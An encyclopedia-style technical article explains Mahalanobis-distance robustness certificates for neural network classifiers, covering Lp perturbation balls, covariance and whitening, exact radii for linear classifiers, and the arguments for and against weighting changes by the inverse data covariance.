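# Mahalanobis-distance robustness of neural network classifiers

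## What do a perturbation model and a robustness certificate say?

A machine-learning classifier has Mahalanobis-distance robustness at a given input if its prediction stays the same under every sufficiently small change to that input, where "small" is relative to how much the data vary. This property is part of the study of adversarial robustness, which concerns how little an input has to change before a neural network's output changes. Every result in that field depends on a perturbation model, the set of changes under which the prediction has to stay the same. Some results also come with a certificate, a proof that no change in that set alters the prediction.

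### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a class. *FocusBranch* (2026), a paper on verifying image classifiers, gives the example of a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The list can also be an applicant's row in a lender's table, with entries for income, loan size and so on. A neural network turns the list x into a score for each class, and its prediction f(x) is the class with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the second highest. A change to the input alters the prediction when a different class gets the highest score.

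Very small changes to an input can make a classifier get it wrong. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, two groups discovered this independently in the early 2010s. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade a classifier by solving an optimization problem to find the right change. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. A person cannot tell an adversarial example from a legitimate input, but the network gets it wrong. Such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a network can pass many tests with random noise and still be vulnerable to them.

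### Local robustness and Lp balls

Write δ for a change to the input and S for the perturbation model. A classifier is locally robust at x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in S.

The condition is called "local" because it concerns one input. How strong the condition is depends on S. Nearly every classifier satisfies it when S contains almost nothing, but no good classifier should satisfy it if S contains the change that turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8.

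Researchers usually take S to be a ball, the set of all changes whose size is at most a radius ε. They commonly measure size with an Lp norm.

- **L1** adds up the absolute changes to all entries. With a radius of 1, an attacker can turn one pixel of the 28 by 28 image from black to white, or change all 784 pixels by about 0.0013 each. In a table, the features share one budget: whatever the attacker spends on income is no longer available for loan size.
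- **L2**, the Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of squared changes. A radius of 1 again allows one pixel to go from black to white, but it also allows a change of about 0.036 in every pixel at once. In a table, it is the straight-line distance between two rows.
- **L-infinity** is the largest change to any single entry. A radius of 1 would admit every possible image, so researchers use much smaller values. At 0.1, every pixel can move by a tenth of its range, whatever the others do. In a table, each feature has its own interval, and all of them can move to the ends of their intervals together.

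Certified defences typically use Lp balls, as *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) notes. It attributes the appeal of Lp attacks to the range of systems they affect, how easy they are to construct, and a rough agreement between Lp size and what people can perceive. Most verifiers focus on L-infinity balls, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes, though verifiers also exist for L1 and L2 balls. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an example competition task with a single image of a handwritten digit, a radius ε and a time limit.

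The convention makes sense for images. In a review of 53 papers, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) points out that all pixels have the same fixed range and that small changes in intensity leave a picture looking much the same. The columns of a table have no common range, so a change of 1 can be negligible in one column and enormous in another.

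### Attacks and certificates

An attack is a search through S for a change that alters the prediction. The most common method, projected gradient descent, computes the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, takes a small step that way, moves back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. If the search succeeds, the network is not robust at that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the altered input. If it fails, the network may or may not be robust there, because attacks are heuristic and can miss adversarial examples, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) stresses.

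A certificate has to cover all of S, which contains infinitely many changes, so testing changes one by one cannot produce one. For a linear classifier with two classes, the inputs at which the two scores are equal form a flat boundary. A formula gives the Euclidean distance from x to that boundary, and no change shorter than this distance can alter the prediction. Deep networks have no such formula. Exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, so in practice the computing time can grow very quickly with network size. Many verifiers therefore compute a cautious lower bound on the margin over all of S. If the bound is positive, the prediction cannot change. If it is negative, the network may still be robust, but the verifier returns no answer.

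Some certificates hold only with a stated probability. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts deterministic methods with randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input and lets the user choose the permitted chance that the certificate is wrong.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which a network is both correct and robust at a given radius. It usually can't be computed exactly, but it can be bounded. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with both a correct prediction and a certificate at that radius, is a lower bound, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

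The gap between the two can be narrow or very wide. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both for pairs of networks with the same architecture. The figures below are for an L-infinity radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
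|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attacked images | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Trained for certification | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The robust accuracy of the network trained for certification is known fairly precisely, since it lies between 65.08% and 68.39%. For the network trained on attacked images, the upper limit is 72.41% and there is practically no lower limit, because the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds. That network may well be the more robust one, but these figures don't show whether it is. Similarly, the robust accuracy of a text classifier in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) lies somewhere between 0% and about 50% when an attacker substitutes words.

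Certified accuracy is also measured on one trained network, and it can be a poor guide to the training method. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits that differed only in the random seed. All reached about 99.4% accuracy. At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the ten networks. The exact spread is uncertain because the study used only ten seeds and one small architecture, but a difference of a few points between two published methods is weak evidence that one is better unless the researchers repeated the training.

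In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues argue that certified or robust accuracy at one preset ε doesn't show how much change each input tolerates. They instead estimate a critical ε for each input, the largest radius at which the prediction provably stays correct. Two networks with the same accuracy at the preset ε can have very different critical values, since one may fail just beyond that radius and the other only at a much larger one.

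A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. On a test set with known labels, certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct predictions. When the network is in use, the correct labels are unknown, and if it is wrong about an applicant, the certificate can guarantee the same wrong prediction for every similar applicant.

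### Variance, covariance and principal directions

Which applicants count as similar depends on how applicants differ, and statisticians have a standard way to describe those differences. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of 396,030 loans from the American lender Lending Club. Two of the table's columns are enough to illustrate the method.

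| | Loan size (dollars) | Annual income (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14,114 | 74,203 |
| Standard deviation | 8,357 | 61,638 |

The variance of a feature is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if people with high incomes tend to take large loans, negative if they tend to take small ones, and zero if there is no linear relation. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the correlation between loan size and income is 0.5. In units of a thousand dollars, the covariance matrix Σ is then:

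| | Loan size | Income |
|---|---|---|
| **Loan size** | 69.8 | 257.6 |
| **Income** | 257.6 | 3,799.2 |

The variances are on the diagonal of Σ, and the covariance is in the other two cells. The matrix also gives the variance of the data in any direction that combines the two features, such as "somewhat more income and slightly more loan". If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, this variance is vᵀΣv.

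An eigenvector of Σ is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, so that Σv = λv. The stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the data along v. The eigenvectors are called the principal directions. With two features, there are two principal directions, at right angles, along which the data vary most and least. In the loan table, the direction of greatest variance is almost entirely income, with about 69 dollars of extra loan for every 1,000 dollars of extra income. Its eigenvalue is about 3,817, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 61,800 dollars. The other direction is almost entirely loan size, with an eigenvalue of about 52 and a standard deviation of about 7,200 dollars.

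This result is mostly due to incomes being larger numbers than loans. The correlation is easier to see if each feature is measured in units of its own standard deviation. Both variances are then 1, and the covariance is 0.5. The principal directions become "both features up together", with eigenvalue 1.5, and "one up and the other down", with eigenvalue 0.5. The variance is three times as large in the first direction as in the second, although the two features have equal variance.

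### One radius for unequal features

An Lp ball has the same radius for every feature, which is a problem when some features vary much more than others. In the loan table, a Euclidean ball with a radius of 5,000 dollars permits a change of 0.6 standard deviations in loan size, which is a noticeably different loan, but only 0.08 standard deviations in income, which is hardly a change.

Rescaling the features can address this, but the result depends on how they are rescaled. Niewzwaag and colleagues map the smallest value of each numerical feature to 0 and the largest to 1, then run L-infinity attacks with a radius of 0.1. Incomes in the original table run from 0 to 8,706,582 dollars. A tenth of that range is about 870,000 dollars, almost twelve times the mean income, while a tenth of the range of loan sizes is 3,950 dollars. A few extreme values can therefore determine how large a change the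 radius allows in every other row. The actual experiment may be less lopsided, because the researchers remove implausible values before rescaling and let attacks alter income but not loan size.

A certificate can also give each feature its own radius. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced such certificates when existing work concentrated on a uniform bound. They can handle differences in scale between features, but Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) that they do not account for correlations.

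Correlations matter even when the scales are equal. With both features again measured in standard deviations, two applicants lie on the edge of a Euclidean ball of radius 1 around the average applicant. Both ask for 5,900 dollars more than the average, but one earns 43,600 dollars more than the average and the other earns 43,600 dollars less. A Euclidean certificate treats them alike because both are at distance 1. Relative to the spread of the data, however, the applicant with the higher income is 0.8 standard deviations from the average and the applicant with the lower income is 1.4. Euclidean distance fits data whose features have equal spread and no correlation, and Erdemir and colleagues note that real tabular data usually have neither property. They instead measure changes with the inverse of the covariance matrix, which replaces the round ball with a Mahalanobis ball, an ellipsoid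 that is long in directions where the data vary a lot and short where they vary little.

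## What does it mean to be robust in Mahalanobis distance?

A classifier is robust in Mahalanobis distance at an input if its prediction is the same everywhere inside an ellipsoid centered on that input. The data covariance determines the ellipsoid's shape, and a single radius ε determines its size.

### The distance and the definition

The Mahalanobis distance between two inputs x and x′ is

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′)),

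where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. With a single feature, Σ is just the variance σ², and the formula becomes |x − x′|/σ, the difference in standard deviations. With several features it also takes account of their correlations. The figures of 0.8 and 1.4 for the two loan applicants are Mahalanobis distances from the average applicant.

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed the distance while comparing groups of people by their skull measurements. The usual reference is Mahalanobis (1936), *On the generalized distance in Statistics*. According to Orlov's encyclopedia entry, *Mahalanobis distance*, the original quantity was a distance between the means of two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. Robustness researchers apply the formula to an input and its altered copy.

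Mahalanobis robustness is local robustness with this distance in place of an Lp norm. A classifier f has it at x with radius ε if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ε.

The ellipsoid is centred on x, even if x is an unusual input, because the mean of the data does not appear in this condition. With one Σ for the whole dataset, the ellipsoid has the same shape for every input. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) instead compute a local covariance from the 500 training inputs nearest to x, which gives each input its own ellipsoid.

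### The ellipsoid

Any change δ is a sum of steps along the principal directions. Let yᵢ be the step along the i-th principal direction and λᵢ the variance of the data in that direction. The squared Mahalanobis length is then a simple sum, which Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write for distances from a mean:

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d.

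The formula divides the change along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction, √λᵢ, before squaring and adding. A change along a single principal direction stays in the ball if its length is at most ε√λᵢ. The Mahalanobis ball is therefore an ellipsoid with semi-axes of length ε√λᵢ along the principal directions.

In the loan table, a radius of ε = 0.1 lets an attacker move an application by up to a tenth of a standard deviation along either principal direction. That is 6,180 dollars in the direction that is almost entirely income, or 720 dollars in the direction that is almost entirely loan size. The radius limits the combined move, so an attacker who uses the full 6,180 dollars cannot also move the application in the other direction.

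If the data do not vary in some direction, its eigenvalue is zero and Σ has no inverse. The natural convention is to give the ball a semi-axis of length zero there, so that it contains no change in that direction. Zero eigenvalues occur often with images, because a covariance matrix computed from 500 neighbours has at most 499 nonzero eigenvalues, while a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Niazi and colleagues keep only the leading directions, and their certificate holds only for changes within the subspace that these directions span, so it does not cover even a small change that leaves the subspace.

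### Whitening turns the ellipsoid into a ball

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates, z = Wx, after which the covariance matrix is the identity. As Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) explain in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, a matrix W has this effect if WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. It follows that

‖Wδ‖₂² = δᵀWᵀWδ = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

so the Euclidean length of a change in whitened coordinates equals its Mahalanobis length in the original ones.

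Let f̃(z) = f(W⁻¹z). This classifier takes a whitened input, converts it back, and applies f. W maps the ellipsoid around x one-to-one onto the Euclidean ball of radius ε around Wx, and f̃(Wx + Wδ) = f(x + δ) for every change δ. Hence f is robust at x with Mahalanobis radius ε exactly when f̃ is robust at Wx with L2 radius ε. In principle, putting a fixed linear layer that computes W⁻¹z in front of the network therefore allows any method that certifies L2 balls to certify Mahalanobis balls.

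*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) describes how whitening turns an L2 ball of radius ε in the original coordinates into an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's semi-axes are ε/√λᵢ, so it is longest where the data vary least. An L2 certificate on whitened inputs is therefore a Mahalanobis certificate on the original inputs, not an L2 certificate with the same radius.

There are infinitely many whitening matrices. One is Σ^(−1/2), the symmetric square root of Σ⁻¹, which keeps the whitened features as close as possible to the original ones. Another rotates the data onto the principal directions and then divides each coordinate by √λᵢ. Any two differ by a rotation, possibly with a reflection. This leaves Euclidean lengths unchanged, so the choice does not affect the Mahalanobis ball.

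The choice of whitening matrix matters if another norm replaces the Euclidean one after whitening, because Lp norms other than L2 depend on the basis, as Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) point out in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. Erdemir and colleagues allow for such norms by writing the perturbation model as ‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the user chooses the matrix Ω. For the Mahalanobis case they factor Σ⁻¹ as UᵀU and set Ω = Uᵀ, but the definition requires Ω = U. The two matrices are the same if U is symmetric, as Σ^(−1/2) is, but if U is triangular they generally describe different ellipsoids.

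Whitening also helps us judge whether a value of ε is large. Each whitened feature has variance 1, so the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the data from their mean equals the number of features, whatever the distribution. Its square root is about 1.4 for a table with two columns and 10 for a table with 100. An ε of 1 therefore allows a substantial change in the first table but a modest one in the second.

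### Standardized features and changes of units

If the features are uncorrelated, the only nonzero entries of Σ are the variances σᵢ², and the squared Mahalanobis length of δ is the sum of δᵢ²/σᵢ². Whitening then means dividing each feature by its standard deviation (standardization), and the axes of the ellipsoid line up with the features. If the variances are also all 1, the Mahalanobis ball is the Euclidean ball.

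Many researchers standardize their data before training a network. Kessy and colleagues note that this doesn't remove correlations between features, so an L2 ball on standardized data is a Mahalanobis ball only when the features are uncorrelated. Erdemir and colleagues also try axis-aligned ellipsoids with weights not based on variance, such as how strongly each feature correlates with the label. These ellipsoids allow larger changes in features that matter more to the prediction, whether or not those features vary more.

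Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the units of the features. Suppose that an invertible matrix A turns each input x into Ax. The covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ, a change δ becomes Aδ, and

(Aδ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Aδ) = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The two loan applicants have Mahalanobis distances of 0.8 and 1.4 from the average whether their incomes are in dollars, cents or standard deviations. The distances also stay the same if someone replaces the column "loan size" with "income minus loan size". Min-max rescaling doesn't change them either, although it made the L-infinity radius depend on the largest income in the loan table. An extreme income can still distort the distances by inflating the variance.

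This invariance holds only if we recompute the covariance matrix after each change of features. Someone who converts the table to thousands of dollars but keeps the old Σ will get distances a thousand times too small. The invariance also applies only to a single classifier expressed in different coordinates. A network trained from scratch on the new features is a different classifier and may have different radii. The invariance does not extend to nonlinear changes, such as replacing income with its logarithm.

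### The exact radius of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the largest radius at which a prediction is robust. The classifier computes a score wᵀx + b and chooses the class by its sign. A change δ adds wᵀδ to the score, so deriving the formula requires finding the largest value of wᵀδ in the Mahalanobis ball.

Write u = Σ^(−1/2)δ for the whitened change, whose Euclidean length is at most ε. Then

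wᵀδ = (Σ^(1/2)w)ᵀu ≤ ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖₂ ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε√(wᵀΣw).

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Both become equalities when u has length ε and points along Σ^(1/2)w, so the worst change δ is proportional to Σw.

The largest value of wᵀx over the unit ball of a norm is the dual norm of w. For Mahalanobis length, this dual norm is √(wᵀΣw), with Σ in place of its inverse. Couellan and Jan (2017), in *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers*, use the same step to train support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. They let each training point lie anywhere in an ellipsoid and subtract the largest resulting drop in score from the point's margin. Their matrix describes measurement error rather than the spread of the data, but the algebra is the same.

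The prediction can change only if the worst change brings the score to zero. The exact radius is therefore

r = |wᵀx + b| / √(wᵀΣw).

Other norms follow the same pattern. *A biobjective approach to robustness based on location planning* (2016) restates the general rule that the distance from a point to a flat boundary is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights. L2 is its own dual, so the L2 distance is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖₂. With more than two classes, one applies the formula to the difference between the winning score and each other score, then takes the smallest result.

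Since wᵀΣw is the variance of the score over the data, r is the number of standard deviations between the score of x and the boundary.

The radius r also measures robustness to random noise. If Gaussian noise with covariance Σ is added to an input with r = 2, the noise in the score has the same standard deviation as the score itself, so the prediction changes with a probability of about 2.3%. Franceschi and colleagues prove that, for any noise covariance, the amount of noise needed to change the prediction with a given small probability is, up to constants, the L2 distance to the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖₂/√(wᵀΣw), which equals r. They extend the result to networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat around the input, with the gradient in place of w. For a deep network, however, using the gradient in the formula only estimates the radius and does not certify it.

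### An example with correlation 0.8

If two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their covariance matrix has eigenvalue 1.8 in the direction where both increase equally, and 0.2 in the direction where one increases as much as the other decreases. A Mahalanobis ball of radius 1 therefore has semi-axes of √1.8 ≈ 1.342 in the first direction and √0.2 ≈ 0.447 in the second.

The changes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) both have a Euclidean length of 0.707. The first follows the correlation and has a Mahalanobis length of 0.707/1.342 = 0.527. The second goes against it and has a Mahalanobis length of 0.707/0.447 = 1.581, three times as much. A Mahalanobis ball of radius 1 contains the first change but not the second.

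Two linear classifiers can both give the same input a score of 1 even though one adds the input's two features and the other subtracts the second feature from the first.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| L2 radius | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Standard deviation of the score, √(wᵀΣw) | 1.897 | 0.632 |
| Mahalanobis radius | 0.527 | 1.581 |

The two classifiers are equally robust in L2, but their Mahalanobis radii differ threefold. At ε = 1, only the second classifier's prediction is robust. The first classifier's score depends on a direction in which the data vary a lot, so an ordinary amount of variation can bring it to zero. The changes that bring the scores to zero are (−0.5, −0.5) for the first classifier and (−0.5, 0.5) for the second.

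For these two classifiers, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is the same in both distances because the weights lie along principal directions. This is not generally the case. For example, a classifier with weights (1, 0) and score 1 uses only the first feature. The shortest Euclidean change that brings its score to zero is (−1, 0), which has Euclidean length 1 and Mahalanobis length 1.667. The shortest change in Mahalanobis distance is (−1, −0.8), which has Mahalanobis length 1. Lowering the second feature doesn't affect the score, but it reduces the Mahalanobis length because two features with a correlation of 0.8 tend to fall together.

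### Other uses of the distance in neural-network research

Several well-known methods use a Mahalanobis distance without providing robustness in the sense defined here.

Mahalanobis distance can also be used to detect anomalies. Kamoi and Kobayashi analyse a method by Lee and colleagues that measures the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features in a network's later layers to the nearest class mean, and flags the input if the distance is large. The method measures distance to a mean rather than between an input and its altered copy, and a small distance does not guarantee that nearby inputs get the same prediction. Detection depends mostly on the feature directions with little variance. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the nine directions with the most variance in the final features classified images with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. Yet those 503 directions alone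 separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers as well as all 512 did.

In metric learning, the matrix is part of the classifier. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, study nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the most common class among the closest training examples. They learn a matrix M from labelled data and use (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), without the square root, to decide which examples are closest. The attacker's change is still measured in L2, and so is the certificate. To make x as close to an example x⁻ of another class as it is to an example x⁺ of its own, an attacker needs an L2 change of length

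[(x − x⁻)ᵀM(x − x⁻) − (x − x⁺)ᵀM(x − x⁺)] / (2‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖₂),

provided that x starts out closer to x⁺. This is the distance to a flat boundary again, with M in the formula for the boundary and an ordinary Euclidean norm for the change. Wang and colleagues found that earlier methods for learning M could make the classifier less robust than plain Euclidean distance.

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, train a network so that the features of each class cluster around a preset mean. They place the means as far apart in Mahalanobis distance as they can, so three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the average distance from a point to the boundary between two classes is roughly half the distance between their means. This result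 applies to the features, but an attacker changes the input, and Pang and colleagues limit that change with an ordinary norm. Their tests on images give evidence of robustness to the attacks they tried, but do not certify robustness to all input changes within any ellipsoid.

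## Why weight directions by the inverse of the data covariance?

Mahalanobis robustness could be defined with any positive definite matrix, so the choice of the inverse data covariance, Σ⁻¹, needs a justification. Researchers have argued that it makes features with different units comparable, keeps altered inputs probable, and matches the way real inputs vary. Each argument depends on premises that do not always hold. Another problem is that the data may vary most in the direction that separates the classes.

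### Features with different units

Using a single radius for features measured in dollars, years and counts requires a way to convert between the units. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by counting altered features, while Erdemir and colleagues use the spread of the data to set the conversion.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the effect of units but ignores correlations. In the German Credit dataset, a table of 1,000 bank customers, Erdemir and colleagues find a correlation of 0.62 between credit amount and repayment period. Suppose an attacker changes both features by half a standard deviation. If one goes up and the other down, the Mahalanobis length of the change is about twice as large as when both go up. This seems right, since a larger loan with a shorter repayment period is an unusual combination.

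Requiring that units not matter almost determines the formula. Suppose M depends on the data only through Σ, and the squared length δᵀMδ stays the same under every invertible linear change of features. Whitening the features makes their covariance the identity, and any further rotation leaves it unchanged. In the whitened features, M must therefore also be unchanged by every rotation, so it is a multiple of the identity. In the original features, M is a multiple of Σ⁻¹.

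The weak premise is that the distance should depend only on the data covariance Σ. A covariance matrix of measurement errors changes with the units in the same way as Σ, so its inverse also gives distances that do not depend on units. Invariance therefore doesn't imply that a change of one standard deviation in income is as serious as a change of one standard deviation in loan size, or determine which features can change at all. Mathov and colleagues list a patient's blood type, a customer's transaction history and the size of a property as features that an attacker cannot alter. These features vary between rows of the data, so a Mahalanobis ball still allows changes in them.

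### Probability under a Gaussian distribution

Another argument concerns how plausible the altered input is. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the log-density at a point x is

log p(x) = C − ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where C = −log((2π)^(n/2)|Σ|^(1/2)),

n is the number of features and |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. Density therefore depends only on the Mahalanobis distance from the mean. If realistic attacks have to produce probable inputs, and the data are Gaussian, it seems to follow that the size of a change should be its Mahalanobis length.

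Mathov and colleagues formalized the idea of a probable input. They call an altered input inconsistent if its probability, given the class label, is at or below a threshold. One of their examples is a record with a year of birth later than the year of death. Erdemir and colleagues adapt this into a condition on densities: an adversarial example x is γ-consistent if f(x | y) ≥ γ, where f is a Gaussian density with mean zero and the covariance matrix Σ_y of class y. Their Theorem 2.1 is that, for adversarial examples generated under the constraint √(δᵀΣ_y⁻¹δ) ≤ ε,

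0 < √(2C − 2 log γ) ≤ ε.

They conclude that examples become more consistent as the Mahalanobis length of the change gets smaller.

If γ is the minimum density for every allowed change, the printed inequality is reversed. A change of length at most ε has a log-density of at least C − ε²/2, so every change in the ball meets the threshold exactly when ε ≤ √(2C − 2 log γ). For example, with two uncorrelated features of variance 1 and γ = 0.05, the square root is 1.52. A radius of 2 then satisfies the printed inequality, although a change of length 2 has a density of only 0.022, and a radius of 1 violates it, although every change in that ball has a density of at least 0.097. The printed version is correct only if γ is the density of one particular change, and then it only restates the constraint.

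A more serious problem is that the proof evaluates the density at δ, while the classifier receives x + δ. The theorem therefore shows that any short δ would be a probable data point on its own, even if adding it makes an unusual applicant more unusual. Erdemir and colleagues also compare 1,660 adversarial examples from two attacks and find an average squared Mahalanobis length of 2.1 for the Euclidean attack and 1.28 for the Mahalanobis attack. They interpret the lower figure as a sign of realism, but it also describes δ rather than x + δ, and the Mahalanobis attack directly limits this length.

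The triangle inequality repairs the argument. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data*, use it to argue that an altered input stays close to the data if the original input was close and the change is short. If x lies at Mahalanobis distance r from the mean, x + δ lies at a distance of at most r + ε. Its log-density is therefore at least C − (r + ε)²/2, compared with C − r²/2 for x, which means that

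p(x + δ) ≥ p(x) · exp(−rε − ε²/2).

The bound is tight because an attacker can reach it by moving x directly away from the mean in whitened coordinates. With two features, a typical r is 1.4, and a change with ε = 1 can reduce the density to about a seventh of its original value. With 100 features, a typical r is 10, and the same change can reduce the density by a factor of exp(10.5), or about 36,000. In that case, ε would have to be below 0.07 to guarantee that the density falls by no more than half.

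When there are many features, an input's density can fall sharply without making the input an outlier. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, counts an altered row as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data exceeds a cutoff from the chi-squared distribution. For 100 Gaussian features, the cutoff that 5% of ordinary rows exceed is 11.15. A perturbation of size ε = 1 can move a row from distance 10 to at most 11, which is still below the cutoff, even though the row's density may fall by a factor of 36,000. In general, an input at distance r cannot cross a cutoff t if ε ≤ t − r. The Gaussian argument therefore supports using Mahalanobis balls around typical inputs, but it does not guarantee that inputs already near the cutoff will stay below it.

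The data also have to be roughly Gaussian. Suppose a feature has two equally large Gaussian clusters, with means −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted with the same mean and variance has its highest density at 0, in the gap between the clusters, where the true density is only about 1/45 of the density at the centre of either cluster. Moving an input from a cluster into the gap therefore makes it more probable under the fitted Gaussian, even though it becomes far less probable under the true distribution.

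Xu and colleagues tested the idea by attacking classifiers of card transactions, loan applicants and advertisement clicks. They estimated the density of the altered rows with a kernel method, which does not assume that the data are Gaussian or follow any other particular distribution. When the attack included a strong penalty on squared Mahalanobis length, most altered rows had log-densities as high as those of many unaltered rows. Without the penalty, the log-densities were much lower. This is good evidence that the penalty helps on real tables, but it does not directly test the full inverse covariance, because they kept only the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Their penalty is therefore zero for changes in the discarded low-variance directions, where a true Mahalanobis ball is narrowest.

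### Resemblance to natural variation

Mahalanobis balls might also be justified by the changes that a classifier will encounter in use. This argument assumes that new inputs differ from old ones in the same way as old inputs differ from each other. The difference between two independently drawn inputs has covariance 2Σ, where Σ is the data covariance, so a Mahalanobis ball has the shape of ordinary differences between inputs.

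*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that a one-step gradient attack on the Adult dataset, a table of census records, produces rows that visibly depart from the original distribution. It attributes this to Lp norms, which limit the size of a change without preserving the relations between features. Niazi and colleagues similarly argue that, for images, isotropic certificates mostly cover changes that never occur in reality. They want certificates for changes such as a slightly larger lesion in an X-ray. They compute their ellipsoids from the covariance of similar images rather than the whole dataset.

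The argument uses differences between inputs to judge changes in a single input, but the two can have different causes. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) consider changes caused by sensor noise, measurement errors, drift and faults in data processing. They argue that each application needs its own model of these changes, possibly a different one for each input, since a temperature sensor may be noisier in hot weather than in cold. They also point out that the changes don't necessarily follow the directions in which the data vary most. White noise, for instance, is equally strong in all directions.

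Two thermometers next to each other show how much the two kinds of change can differ in Mahalanobis length. Suppose that the temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees over the year and each thermometer adds an independent error of 0.1 degrees. If the weather warms by one degree, both readings rise, and the change has a Mahalanobis length of 0.1. If one thermometer develops a fault and reads one degree too high, the length is about 7. A Mahalanobis ball with a radius of 1 therefore contains the change in weather but not the fault, even though the operator may want protection against the fault.

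The effect of the assumed shape depends on the classifier and the data. Scher and Trügler estimated how likely random noise was to change each prediction, once with isotropic noise and once with randomly correlated noise of the same total variance. The two estimates differed for a small classifier of iris flowers but were very similar for a network that classifies radar returns with 32 features. These results show that shape can matter, but they don't show that Σ is the right shape, because neither covariance matrix came from the data.

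### Changes that alter the true label

Robustness to a change is desirable only if the correct answer stays the same. Niazi and colleagues used a classifier that detects smiles, and the changes they sampled to photographs of faces included altered smiles and open or closed mouths. Smiles vary a lot between photographs, so an ellipsoid that follows the variation in the data may contain both smiling and unsmiling versions of the same face. If it does, a certificate for that ellipsoid would guarantee some wrong predictions.

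Lp certificates have the same problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on handwritten digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. They tried to turn images into different digits within that radius. For images altered by hand, people changed their answer 88% of the time, and the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. For images altered automatically, the figures were 37% and 60%. The network disagreed with people because its predictions provably stayed the same while the digits changed.

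A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With such a distance, copying the label of the nearest labelled example would always give the right answer. There is no particular reason to expect a matrix computed without labels to give a distance close to this standard.

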